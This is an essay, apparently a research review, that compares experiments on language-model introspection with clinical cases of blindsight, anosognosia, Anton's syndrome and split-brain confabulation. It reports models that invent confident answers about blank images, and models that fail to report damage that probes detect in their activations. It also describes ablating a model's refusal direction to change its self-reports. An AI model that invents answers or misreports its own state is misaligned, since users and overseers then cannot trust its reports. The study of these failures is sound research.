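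The results from tests that allow only two answers are the weaker part of this evidence. If a model has just read that it is obsessed with sushi and can answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", it could reasonably choose "injected thought". The three-way test removes that problem, but the models failed it in different ways. Llama confused the two kinds of interference. Qwen stopped reporting either kind, which seems to reflect a change in its criterion for reporting interference and is little evidence of whether it could tell the two kinds apart.

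Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two answers does not prove introspection, but they do not conclude that these models lack it. They also admit that identifying the source of a disturbance is a separate skill. A system could monitor its own states without identifying their source, as people do when they notice a bad mood but cannot say what caused it.

### Two standards for introspection

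Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, and they show how easily a test can fail to require it. In one type of experiment, which appears to test whether a model can read its own activations, researchers sort inputs by some measurement of those activations, show the model examples, and ask it to sort new ones. On two versions of one such test with three categories, Gemma-3-27B was right 48% and 42% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only two names from each question was right 57% and 50% of the time. Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection.

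The second condition is second-order computation, and accurate reports are not enough to establish it. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. The rule could detect injections reliably and would have privileged access, but it would not represent the model's state, just as a bimetallic strip bends when heated without representing the temperature.

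In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey had set out four criteria, which overlap with these conditions.

| Lindsey's criterion | What it requires | Nearest condition in Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | None, since a true report may be a guess or an inference |
| Grounding | The report would change if the state changed | Privileged access |
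| Internality | The state affects the report inside the model, without the model reading its own output | Privileged access, which also excludes inference from the prompt |
| Metacognitive representation | The report comes from a representation of the state, not straight from the state | Second-order computation |

The disagreement is over the last row. Lindsey's experiment meets that criterion only in the sense that "yes, I detect an injected thought" is not a direct translation of "bread" into words. Singh and colleagues ask for more, and suggest three properties that might be enough. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality. Later processing should use it, for example to hedge an answer. Very large activations, its usual cue, should not trigger it when there is no injection. They offer no single test to settle the question, partly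 because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

### A default "no" that an injection switches off

Researchers can look inside a model for the process that produces its reports, which is much harder with a patient. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did this in Gemma3-27B, using a tool that breaks part of each layer's computation into many separate features.

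Some features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, promote the answer "No". The most influential gate is most active when nobody has injected anything, and becomes less active as an injection grows stronger, whichever way the vector points. Hundreds of thousands of features upstream of the gates, which the researchers call evidence carriers, each respond to disturbances in their own direction and, when active, help to reduce the gates' activity. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal text. When enough carriers are active, the model stops defaulting to "No" and reports an injection.

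The researchers tested this by changing the gates' values. When they reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into normal ones, the model reported injections that had not happened in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming. When the researchers started the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model still named the right concept 46.2% of the time with the gates reset, compared with 57.7% without the reset. This difference is good evidence that detecting and naming rely on separate mechanisms.

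Features that promote "Yes" had no comparable effect, which is also evidence against the injection directly pushing the model towards "yes". But many of the gates are active around negative answers to questions in general. If an injection suppresses a general tendency to answer "no", answers to other questions should shift too. Running the control used by Hahami and colleagues on this model would show whether they do.

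The gate is weak in the base model, which reports injections at random, so post-training seems to build it. To find out which stage is responsible, the researchers tested the successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B that its developers publish. After supervised fine-tuning, the model reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was not. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, false alarms fell to about zero and the model reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one. Swapping the better and worse answers in the training pairs made the model worse at telling the two cases apart, while the topic of the pairs hardly mattered. The model improved without being trained to look inward. Preference training seems to have given it a firm default answer of "no", which an injection could then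 disturb.

This explains how the model comes to answer yes, but not what that answer means. A large set of feature detectors feeding a default answer could be the beginnings of a monitor or an elaborate version of the rule that responds to large activations. The study does not show that the model uses the signal for anything except its report.

### Whether something changed, and where

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined detection and location in one task. A prompt lists ten labelled words or word pieces. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must give the label of the altered item or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so it cannot depend on anything the model has already written in its reply. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the items, with the lowest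 and highest results in brackets.

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

These models are small, and their results are well above the 10% expected from guessing a position. But the results come from the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so they would be worse for a typical concept.

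Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, 3% to 4% of each model's total, that influence whether the model reports any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it reports. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at a second position, the model usually named the second position. When they reset the gate heads to their normal values, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still supplied the location.

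That last result resembles blindsight more closely than most findings in models, because the model contains information about where the change occurred but reports no change. To complete the parallel, researchers could reset the gate heads and remove "none" from the permitted answers. If the model still chose the right position, its behavior would match DB's when Weiskrantz asked him to guess.

The gates in the two studies are different components. In Gemma3-27B, they were features in the parts of a layer that process each token separately, and removing whole layers of attention hardly affected detection. The difference may come from the tasks. An injection at one word in a list can affect the answer only after attention heads carry its signal to the end of the prompt, whereas an injection that covers the question and the reply is already present where the model forms its answer.

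Two controls help decide between the rival explanations. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size, the models found the position less often than chance. If any disturbance just made the answer "none" less likely, the models would have guessed positions and been right about 10% of the time. Accuracy was also low when an item was replaced with the concept's own word and nothing was injected. This second control is weaker because another word in a list may not look odd. The task has no equivalent of the gaslight trials, which would show whether a strange prompt also opens the gate.

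Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. They argue that, by Lindsey's criteria, a model introspects if its report depends on an internal change and does not just translate that change into words. Their evidence supports this claim for reports of the injection's position, but does not address whether the model can identify the injected concept. It also leaves open Singh and colleagues' question of whether the gate represents a change or is merely affected by one.

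### Why do some models report injections and others not?

In *LLM Introspection*, the latest attempt to bring these results together, Shiller (2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models in December and tested how much each alternative to introspection could explain. Shiller calls the overall picture "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it, but do not refute it. This conclusion depends partly on Shiller's stated assumption that current training should not be expected to produce introspection. A reader who did expect it could regard the same mixed results as signs of an early and unreliable form of the ability.

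Model size does not predict well which models detect injections. Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-235B detect them, and Ferrara's eight models, none larger than 15 billion parameters, did not. But Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection under any condition, while Qwen3-32B, less than half its size, did. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result for one of the largest open models, although Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model could detect injections. Part of this disagreement is about scoring, because the null result comes from a strict rule that requires the model to detect an injection and name the concept in the same reply. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect every injection and identify 84% of the concepts,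 although training on detection alone did little to improve identification.

The kind and strength of the change seem to matter more. Singh et al. and Zou et al. both searched for the layer and strength that worked best for each model. Ferrara mostly scaled or removed parts of the normal computation, which is closer to the random vectors that the models in Zou et al. failed to locate. A model's failure to detect one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that it would miss another. Positive results are also limited, because a model that detects only well-chosen concept vectors at well-chosen layers may detect nothing that happens in ordinary use.

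The wording of a prompt can change whether the same model detects the same injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B. When the prompt didn't mention injections and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, both models gave more false alarms and correctly detected fewer injections. Larger models may just handle awkward questions better, which would look like better access to their own internal states.

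Trained denial has perhaps the largest effect. When the researchers removed from Gemma3-27B the direction in its activations that produces refusals, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. It is tempting to say that the model became better at detecting injections. But its sensitivity afterwards was

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) ≈ 1.81,

and the unmodified model would have had the same d′ if its true false-alarm rate was about 0.12%. It would take some 2,500 blank trials without a single false alarm to exclude a rate that low. So the model may have had just as much information before, and needed more of it to say yes.

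*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Keeling, 2026) gives a reason to favour this reading. Safety training made models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects, and removing the refusal direction reversed these effects. Because this intervention changed so many answers about minds, it probably moved a general criterion.

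In a second intervention, the researchers trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations throughout, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points for concepts not used to train it, with no false alarms. A looser criterion alone cannot explain this gain, because the criterion would have had to move by at least 2.3 standard deviations, which would have raised the false-alarm rate from 0.12% to more than 20%. The researchers think the vector mainly strengthens an existing process, because detection still worked best at much the same layers, but it may also have added part of the skill.

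None of this can settle what Claude detects, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. Shiller therefore says it is up to researchers with that access to show that their models differ from the open ones. They could begin by running the gaslight trials and by asking unrelated questions, scoring those questions by how far the model shifts toward "yes" instead of how often it answers yes.

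## How can a person or a model be unaware of a deficit?

A concept injection lasts only a reply or two, but a stroke can paralyse an arm permanently, and compressing a model changes every computation it makes from then on. To notice a lasting loss, a person or model needs something to compare its present state with, such as a memory of how things used to be or an expectation of what should happen next. Many theories of anosognosia try to explain how that comparison fails. Researchers have recently compressed language models and looked for a similar failure in them.

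### Patients who deny paralysis or blindness

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word anosognosia in 1914 for patients who failed to acknowledge hemiplegia, a paralysis of one side of the body. The paralysis is usually on the left, after damage to the right half of the brain. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2025), such patients say they can raise the arm, walk or even climb stairs. When they try and fail, some say they have done it. *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2020) describes others who blame a fall or arthritis, or say they don't want to move just now.

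Hulbig puts the rate of denial at 10% to 18% among patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke. The denial usually fades, but until then patients may fall trying to get out of bed.

Clinicians assess the condition by asking increasingly direct questions. They ask why the patient is in hospital, then whether the left arm can move. Finally, they ask the patient to reach for the interviewer's hand with that arm and say whether they did. On a scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, patients who admit the paralysis after a failed attempt are moderate cases, and those who insist that they moved are severe ones. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (2025) reports that about a third of patients claimed to have moved when the task needed one arm, and about half when it needed both.

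Bottini and colleagues suggest that the moderate and severe cases may have different causes. A patient who admits the paralysis after trying to move may simply have assumed, from a lifetime of experience, that the arm would move. But one who insists that the arm moved seems to have lost the ability to monitor the movement.

People with Anton's syndrome deny that they are blind. Damage to the visual areas at the back of both halves of the brain has destroyed their sight, though their pupils may still react to light, as *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (2026) explains. The syndrome is rare, with fewer than 30 cases published since 1965, according to *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* (Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues, 2021). That paper describes JC, who went blind at 39 after bleeding in his brain. At home he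 tripped over furniture and told his wife, "you have a mess here". He asked for the keys to his truck because, he said, it was badly parked. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied any loss of sight and gave false accounts of her surroundings.

JC's case is complicated because he also had bleeding inside both eyes and a poor memory, and for a time he believed he was dead. Drugs relieved that delusion, but he went on denying his blindness. Most people blinded by damage to the brain's visual areas know that they are blind, so that damage alone can't explain JC's denial. He also had damage in the right frontal and parietal lobes, and Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues suggest that this impaired his ability to monitor himself.

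DB, who had blindsight, could point to a light that he denied seeing. JC, who had Anton's syndrome, claimed to see a room but could not find his way around it. Together the two conditions form a double dissociation between using visual information and reporting that one sees.

### The comparator account

*Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) reviews an explanation of how someone could try to lift a paralysed arm and believe it had moved. The explanation is based on a standard model of how the brain controls movement, in which a normal movement involves these steps.

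1. The person intends to lift the arm, and the brain prepares a motor command.
2. A copy of the command goes to a predictor, which works out what the movement should feel and look like.
3. This prediction is the main basis for the person's awareness of moving.
4. Signals from the body and the eyes carry information about what the arm really did.
5. A comparator checks the prediction against those signals. If they differ by enough, it sends an error signal, which corrects the person's awareness.

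When the arm is paralysed, the last step should produce a large error. If no error signal comes, the prediction leaves the patient with the experience of having moved the arm. On this view, the false experience comes from the same process that normally gives a true one, so the patient isn't inventing an excuse. Healthy people also notice only the larger differences between what they meant to do and what they did.

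Researchers disagree about which step fails.

| Account | Intention and prediction | Why there is no error signal | Does it explain the feeling of having moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman | Missing | The comparator works, but it expects no movement and finds none | Not easily |
| Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert | Intact | Signals about the motionless arm don't arrive, or the patient neglects them | Yes |
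| Berti and colleagues | Intact | The comparator itself is damaged | Yes |

Muscle recordings could help decide between them, because an intention to move should tense certain muscles even if the arm stays still. When Gold and colleagues asked a patient to squeeze with his weak hand, his chest muscles did not contract on either side, as Heilman would predict. But this patient could apparently squeeze a little, so the diagnosis is doubtful. Berti's group later found that when another patient tried to reach, a muscle at the back of the neck tensed on the paralysed side.

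Jenkinson and colleagues tested whether patients could still plan movements of the paralysed arm. They showed eight patients with anosognosia a picture of a handle at various angles and asked how they would grasp it with that hand. They compared the answers with how the patients grasped a real handle with the good hand, which should mirror the planned grasp. The answers matched the real grasps about 80% of the time, no worse than in ten patients who knew they were paralysed. Heilman's account does not easily explain this result, since planning seems to survive.

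Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether the intention to move produces the false experience of moving. They gave paralysed patients a realistic rubber hand in place of their own left hand, and the patients took it for theirs. The experimenters told the patient to move the hand, to expect someone else to move it, or to expect no movement. In the critical condition, the rubber hand then stayed still. Afterwards they asked, "Did your left hand move?"

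The four patients with anosognosia were more likely than the four without it to say that the motionless hand had moved, but only when they had meant to move it themselves. When they expected someone else to move it, they correctly reported that it had stayed still. They could therefore see the hand, which rules out neglect, and could notice when an expected movement didn't happen. Their own intention seems to have outweighed what they saw.

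In signal detection theory, these answers are false alarms. Intending to move might have weakened the effect of the visual evidence or lowered the criterion for saying "it moved". The patients without anosognosia received the same instructions and showed no such effect, so neither change is a normal result of trying to move. However, each group had only four patients, so the finding needs support from other evidence.

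Some of that support comes from anatomy. Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control*, mapped the brain damage in patients who insisted they could move a paralysed limb. Denial was associated with damage to areas that prepare movements, particularly premotor areas 6 and 44, and to motor area 4 and the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position. The researchers suggest that the brain may monitor a function with the same network that carries it out. If so, a single injury could both remove an ability and keep the person from noticing the loss. However, Bottini and colleagues mention a study by Karnath's group that links denial to a different area, the posterior insula, which lies deeper in the brain.

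### Why the belief survives the evidence

A missing error signal explains why a patient doesn't notice one failed movement, but not why the patient still expects to walk after several falls and a week in bed. In *Anosognosia for plegia*, a study of 64 paralysed stroke patients, Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004) found that some patients with anosognosia did not notice their failures as they happened. Others noticed them but soon forgot, and seemed unable to update what they believed about their bodies.

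One explanation treats the belief as a weighted average of what the person already thinks and what the new evidence shows:

new estimate = (w₁ × old estimate + w₂ × evidence) / (w₁ + w₂).

The weights stand for how precise, or trustworthy, the brain takes each source to be. Suppose a patient starts out certain that the arm works (100%) and then sees it fail completely (0%). If the old belief and a single failure have equal weight, one failure cuts the estimate to 50%, and 20 failures cut it to about 5%. If the old belief has 99 times the weight of a single failure, the estimate is still about 83% after 20 failures, so the patient would be updating by the normal rule but far too slowly.

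*Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (2021) tested this idea in 26 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Its task measured how patients revised their beliefs about their movements before and after acting, on both sides of space. The researchers estimated the weights from the patients' confidence ratings and scores on tests of neglect. In a related study, *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, healthy volunteers who had practised with unreliable visual feedback became worse at noticing errors in their own movements, perhaps because they had learned to give the feedback less weight.

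An older theory is that patients deny the paralysis because they can't bear it. Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives what the patients had been like before the stroke. Patients with anosognosia had more often used denial to cope with trouble, according to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*. This evidence is weak because relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysis may remember that person as more prone to denial than they were.

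Emotion does seem to play some role. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, induced positive and negative emotions in 11 patients with anosognosia and 10 patients with normal awareness. Only the negative emotions affected awareness. But Marcel and colleagues found that patients don't usually overestimate their other abilities, which a general wish to avoid bad news can't easily explain.

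Many researchers now think that several causes combine. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, studied brain scans of 174 stroke patients and linked unawareness of paralysis to disconnections in three brain networks, which serve movement, emotion and attention. JC's case suggests the same for blindness, with one injury causing the loss of sight and another preventing him from recognising it. An editorial by Pia, Amador and colleagues (2026), *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, also concludes that no single mechanism can fully explain impaired awareness.

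### One patient can give different answers

A patient may deny that an arm is paralysed but admit that a leg is, or the reverse. Some patients recognise that they can't move an arm but insist that it belongs to someone else. If each function has its own comparator within its own network, an injury could disable one comparator and spare the others. But separate comparators wouldn't explain why a patient gives different answers about the same limb.

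Patients' words and actions can disagree in both directions. Some patients deny their paralysis but stay in bed, while others admit it and then try to walk. Denial can also affect what patients do, not just what they say. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues mention an experiment in which patients with anosognosia chose to tie shoelaces, which takes two hands, over a task that needed only one.

Other experiments have found that patients who deny their paralysis can still have implicit knowledge of it. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes one by Nardone and colleagues, in which patients responded to targets while distracting words appeared. Words about paralysis, but not neutral words, slowed patients with anosognosia more than they slowed healthy people. Bottini and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Fotopoulou's group that found implicit knowledge with a verbal task. In *Phenomenology and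 neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (2011), five of 12 patients who denied their paralysis showed implicit awareness of it, and three became aware of it when they tried to act.

Slower responses to a word show that it has some special significance for the patient, but not that the patient is hiding a complete belief that "my left arm is paralysed". Patients hear doctors talk about the paralysis every day, so words related to it could become upsetting even if the patients never accept that they are paralysed.

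The wording of a question can change a patient's answer even when the facts it asks about are the same. Marcel and colleagues asked paralysed patients how well they could do tasks that need both hands, and then how well the examiner could do them if he were in the patient's present condition. Some patients overestimated their own ability but not the examiner's. Both answers depend on knowing about the same paralysis, so a faulty comparator alone can't explain the difference. Some patients also gave different answers to "Are either of your arms weak?" and "Is it ever naughty?"

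Seeing oneself from outside can have a lasting effect on awareness. In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues filmed a patient with severe anosognosia while asking about her left arm and inviting her to reach with it. She first reached with her right arm, and when they asked her to use the left, she did nothing. When she later watched the recording, her awareness returned suddenly and permanently. Her mood worsened, and she said that during her denial she had kept hoping she could move.

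The video may have helped because she saw herself as an observer would, or because she was no longer trying to move while she judged the result. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that her complete recovery left no chance to test these explanations separately. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* reports the same recovery in two more patients, one 15 days and one 89 days after a stroke. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025) found that video feedback and practice at noticing one's errors were among the more promising treatments, while some others had only brief effects.

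One treatment, cold water in the ear, stimulates the balance organs and briefly lets some patients recognise that they are paralysed. Berti's group suggests that the stimulation activates brain areas that also serve the comparator, and so revives whatever part of it has survived. This brief awareness is hard to explain if patients simply can't face the truth, because the paralysis is just as bad while the effect lasts. In one patient, weak electrical stimulation over the premotor cortex had a narrower effect. He recognised his paralysis only when he tried to move with his eyes open, and still denied it when he judged movements he had not attempted.

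### Models with compressed weights

Developers usually store each of a language model's weights as a 16-bit number. To save memory, they can round the weights to 8 bits, which allow 256 values, or to 4 bits, which allow only 16. This rounding, called quantization, can make the model less accurate. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested whether four open models could detect that they had been quantized.

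The researchers asked each model whether anything inside it had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 versions, with the answer options in different orders. The answers did not amount to a usable self-report. The 8-bit models answered much like the originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. Results also varied widely with the compression method.

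The table shows whether these models had lost anything, as measured by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Changes are in percentage points, and averages are over the compression methods.

| Model | Score at 16 bits | Average change at 8 bits | Average change at 4 bits | Largest loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
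| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −6.4 | −11.0 | −25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −15.7 | −43.3 |

In three of the four models, compression to 8 bits changed the mechanism but made almost no difference to the score, so there was hardly any deficit to be unaware of. Qwen3-32B at 4 bits more closely resembles a patient with a deficit. Its score fell from 69.1 to 25.8 with the simplest method, which rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Yet its reports of quantization, averaged over the methods, stayed much the same.

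The questions also differ from those that clinicians ask, which are about abilities, such as "Can you move your left arm?" Asking a model "Are your weights quantized?" is more like asking a patient whether an artery in the brain is blocked, which nobody expects a patient to feel directly. To test for anosognosia more closely, researchers could ask the original and compressed models to predict their scores on the same test, and check whether the predictions fall when the scores do.

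The models contained the information they failed to report. Izawa and colleagues gave identical prompts to the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions and trained a probe to identify the version from the activations at the last token. Before the first compressed layer, the probe was right a third of the time, no better than chance. Immediately after that layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time, and its accuracy stayed above 80% to the end of the model.

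The patients' own responses showed implicit knowledge, whereas only an outside probe detected this signal. The probe's success isn't surprising, because the rounding errors are fixed and so distort every computation in a consistent way. A classifier can learn to recognise that distortion without measuring how severe it is.

### Rereading is not like watching a video

Izawa and colleagues, inspired by the video treatment, also showed each model one of its own answers to an ordinary question before asking about its condition. This did not consistently help.

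Those answers contained very little evidence of compression. When an uncompressed model read text from all three versions, a probe on its activations identified the source just under 40% of the time, against 33% for guessing. For Gemma-3-27B, the probe recognised 47.6% of the 4-bit texts but did no better than chance on the 8-bit ones. The woman who watched her video could plainly see that her arm stayed still, but a compressed model's answer usually looks like any other, so even a perfect observer might learn little from it. The result therefore doesn't show that models can't learn about themselves from outside. A fairer test would show a badly damaged model its own wrong answers beside the correct ones.

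Comparing answers did help the uncompressed models that Izawa and colleagues trained to judge the texts. They were right only about 38% of the time when they saw one answer at a time, but when they saw answers from all three versions together, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. They still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit answers. So recognising damage in text seems to require an undamaged example for comparison, which a compressed model reading its own reply doesn't have.

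### Training a model to name its compression

Izawa and colleagues then tried to teach models to use the internal signal. They trained one small set of extra weights, attached it to all three versions of a model, and rewarded each version for stating its own number of bits. The prompts were identical, so a version could answer correctly only by using some difference inside it. All four models learned to answer perfectly, even with question wordings not used in training. As a check, the researchers repeated the training on two of the models, using three identical 16-bit copies of each, and accuracy stayed at chance.

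The skill was limited to the compression method used in training. When the researchers compressed the models in other ways, every 8-bit version answered "16-bit". Accuracy fell sharply even when they kept the same method and changed only how many weights it rounds together. Training on two methods did not solve the problem. The models had learned to attach labels to particular patterns, much as Ferrara's models learned to name the emotional states in their training but not new ones.

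Training also made the compressed models more likely to answer yes when asked whether they were modified or quantized. But it had the same effect on the uncompressed models, so much of the apparent recovery of awareness was a rise in false alarms.

The comparator account suggests that these models lack a standard for detecting failure. A patient's brain predicts what a movement should feel like, and healthy people use that prediction to notice when a movement fails. A compressed model has no obvious record of its activations before compression. Izawa and colleagues think that language models probably never developed such a monitor, whereas patients had one and lost it. They propose training a model to memorise the normal pattern of its activations so that it can report departures from it. This might work for kinds of damage absent from its training, whereas training on labels for known methods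 did not.

### Describing an image that is blank

Models that take images as well as text can produce something that looks more like Anton's syndrome. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine open models 1,000 questions about photographs, such as how many of a certain object were in the picture. They then asked the same questions with a plain black image in place of the photograph.

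Hong and Quan sorted the results by three tests. They first measured whether the black image made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable. If it did, they checked whether it also changed the probabilities of the words in the answer. Finally, they checked whether the model gave an ordinary answer or said it could not see anything. The table shows the results for all nine models together and for four of them.

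| Model | Registers the blank but invents an answer | Registers the blank and refuses | Registers the blank, but it barely affects the answer | Doesn't register the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 28.1% | 47.8% | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9% | 98.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.1% | 55.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 71.8% | 8.1% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Molmo2-4B | 31.9% | 0.1% | 25.2% | 42.8% |

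An earlier version of the paper put the first figure at 75.9%, because it counted many explicit refusals as invented answers. Hong and Quan withdrew that claim. The corrected 28.1% includes only cases that passed both of the first two tests. Invented answers of all kinds made up about 47% of the total.

Probes distinguished blank images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, including Molmo2-4B, which often failed to register the blank according to the first test. The results differ because the first test depends on what the model is likely to write, whereas the probes use its activations.

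An invented answer can look normal. Two people who did not know the scores read a sample of the replies. In 20 of 25 cases where the model had registered the blank and invented an answer, they found no sign in the text that anything was wrong. JC's remark about the mess in his house would also have sounded ordinary to someone who did not know he was blind.

In both people and models, missing visual information is not enough to produce the false account. Most people with cortical blindness know that they can't see, and Qwen3-VL nearly always reports that the image is blank. Making a model larger doesn't reliably help. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, invented answers of this kind rose from 25.5% at 7 billion parameters to 40.1% at 72 billion. Hong and Quan suspect that better post-training explains the improvement in Qwen3-VL, but they can't separate its effect from that of other changes. When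 they tried to fix the problem by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its answers to real photographs over its answers to blank ones, its rate of invented answers to blank images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

However, the models did not have the deficit that defines Anton's syndrome. Their vision was working, but the picture was black. They were more like a sighted person in a dark room who is asked how many chairs there are and says four. Nobody asked the models whether they could see, so they had no chance to deny being blind. The questions presupposed a picture, and a model could reasonably guess some of the answers, whereas JC talked about his truck unprompted. It is also unknown whether his brain registered the absence of sight the way the models' activations registered the blank picture.

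To get closer to Anton's syndrome, researchers would have to disable the part of a model that processes images, leave the photograph in place, and ask whether the model can see it. They would also need to ask the intact model the same question, once with the same photograph and once with a black image, to find out whether the answer depends on the model's vision, the picture or neither.

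## Why do people and models give false reasons for what they did?

Some patients who deny that an arm is paralyzed blame arthritis when it doesn't move. Confabulation of this kind is hard to prove because the researcher has to know the real cause of what the person did. Split-brain surgery made that possible by letting researchers send the information behind an action to one half of a patient's brain and then question the other half about it.

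### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres, is the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have cut it in a small number of people with severe epilepsy to keep seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left one usually produces speech. If a picture appears briefly on the left while one of these "split-brain" patients looks straight ahead, it reaches only the right hemisphere, so the patient typically can't name it.

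Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known test in 1978. They showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a patient called P.S. and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, matching the claw, and to a shovel with his left, matching the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* notes that one would expect his left hemisphere to explain the chicken but not the shovel.

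P.S. would have been accurate to say he didn't know why his hand was pointing at the shovel, but he could see both the hand and the shovel, and that was enough for him to invent a sensible reason.

Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that makes sense of what the person has just done. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes it as fitting new information into the story people tell about themselves. In one example, the word "walk" reaches only the right hemisphere. The patient gets up and walks, then gives a fluent reason that has nothing to do with the word. In another of Gazzaniga's tests, the right hemisphere received "smile" and the left received "face". The patient drew a smiling face and, when Gazzaniga asked why, replied that nobody wants a sad face around.

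According to the hypothesis, the same process also gives healthy people their ordinary sense of why they act. The chicken-claw test can't support that part, because healthy people haven't had surgery that separates the cause of an action from the process that explains it. P.S. was also an unusual patient. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga describe him as the first split-brain patient with extensive language skills in both hemispheres.

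### How separate are the hemispheres?

The usual account of P.S.'s answer assumes that the snow scene never reached the process that produced his speech. In 2017 Yair Pinto's group challenged the idea that the hemispheres are that isolated. They asked two patients to detect, locate, match and name things in each half of the visual field, answering with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. On the classic view, only the left hand should do well with things on the left. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, report that performance in most tasks depended on which side the picture was on, but that this effect never changed with the way the patients answered. Even spoken answers about the left side were well above chance. The group concluded that perception is divided in these patients but that one conscious agent controls the responses.

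*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) is a joint review by researchers from both sides of the dispute. They agree that patients can report the presence and position of things anywhere in the visual field, with either hand or in words. Early patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may therefore have meant that they couldn't identify or name what was there. Patients can also tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended, but most can't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same.

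Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied to Pinto's group in 2017 that the hemispheres might exchange information without sharing one awareness. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways this could happen.

- Cross-cueing. One hemisphere makes a tiny movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can pick up. Patients have usually had years since the operation to develop such signals.
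- Control of the hand on the same side. Either hemisphere may be able to guide either arm in simple pointing, so a correct answer with the "wrong" hand needn't involve any exchange of information.
- Deeper connections. The surgery leaves pathways below the cortex intact, and these may carry rough information about where something is.

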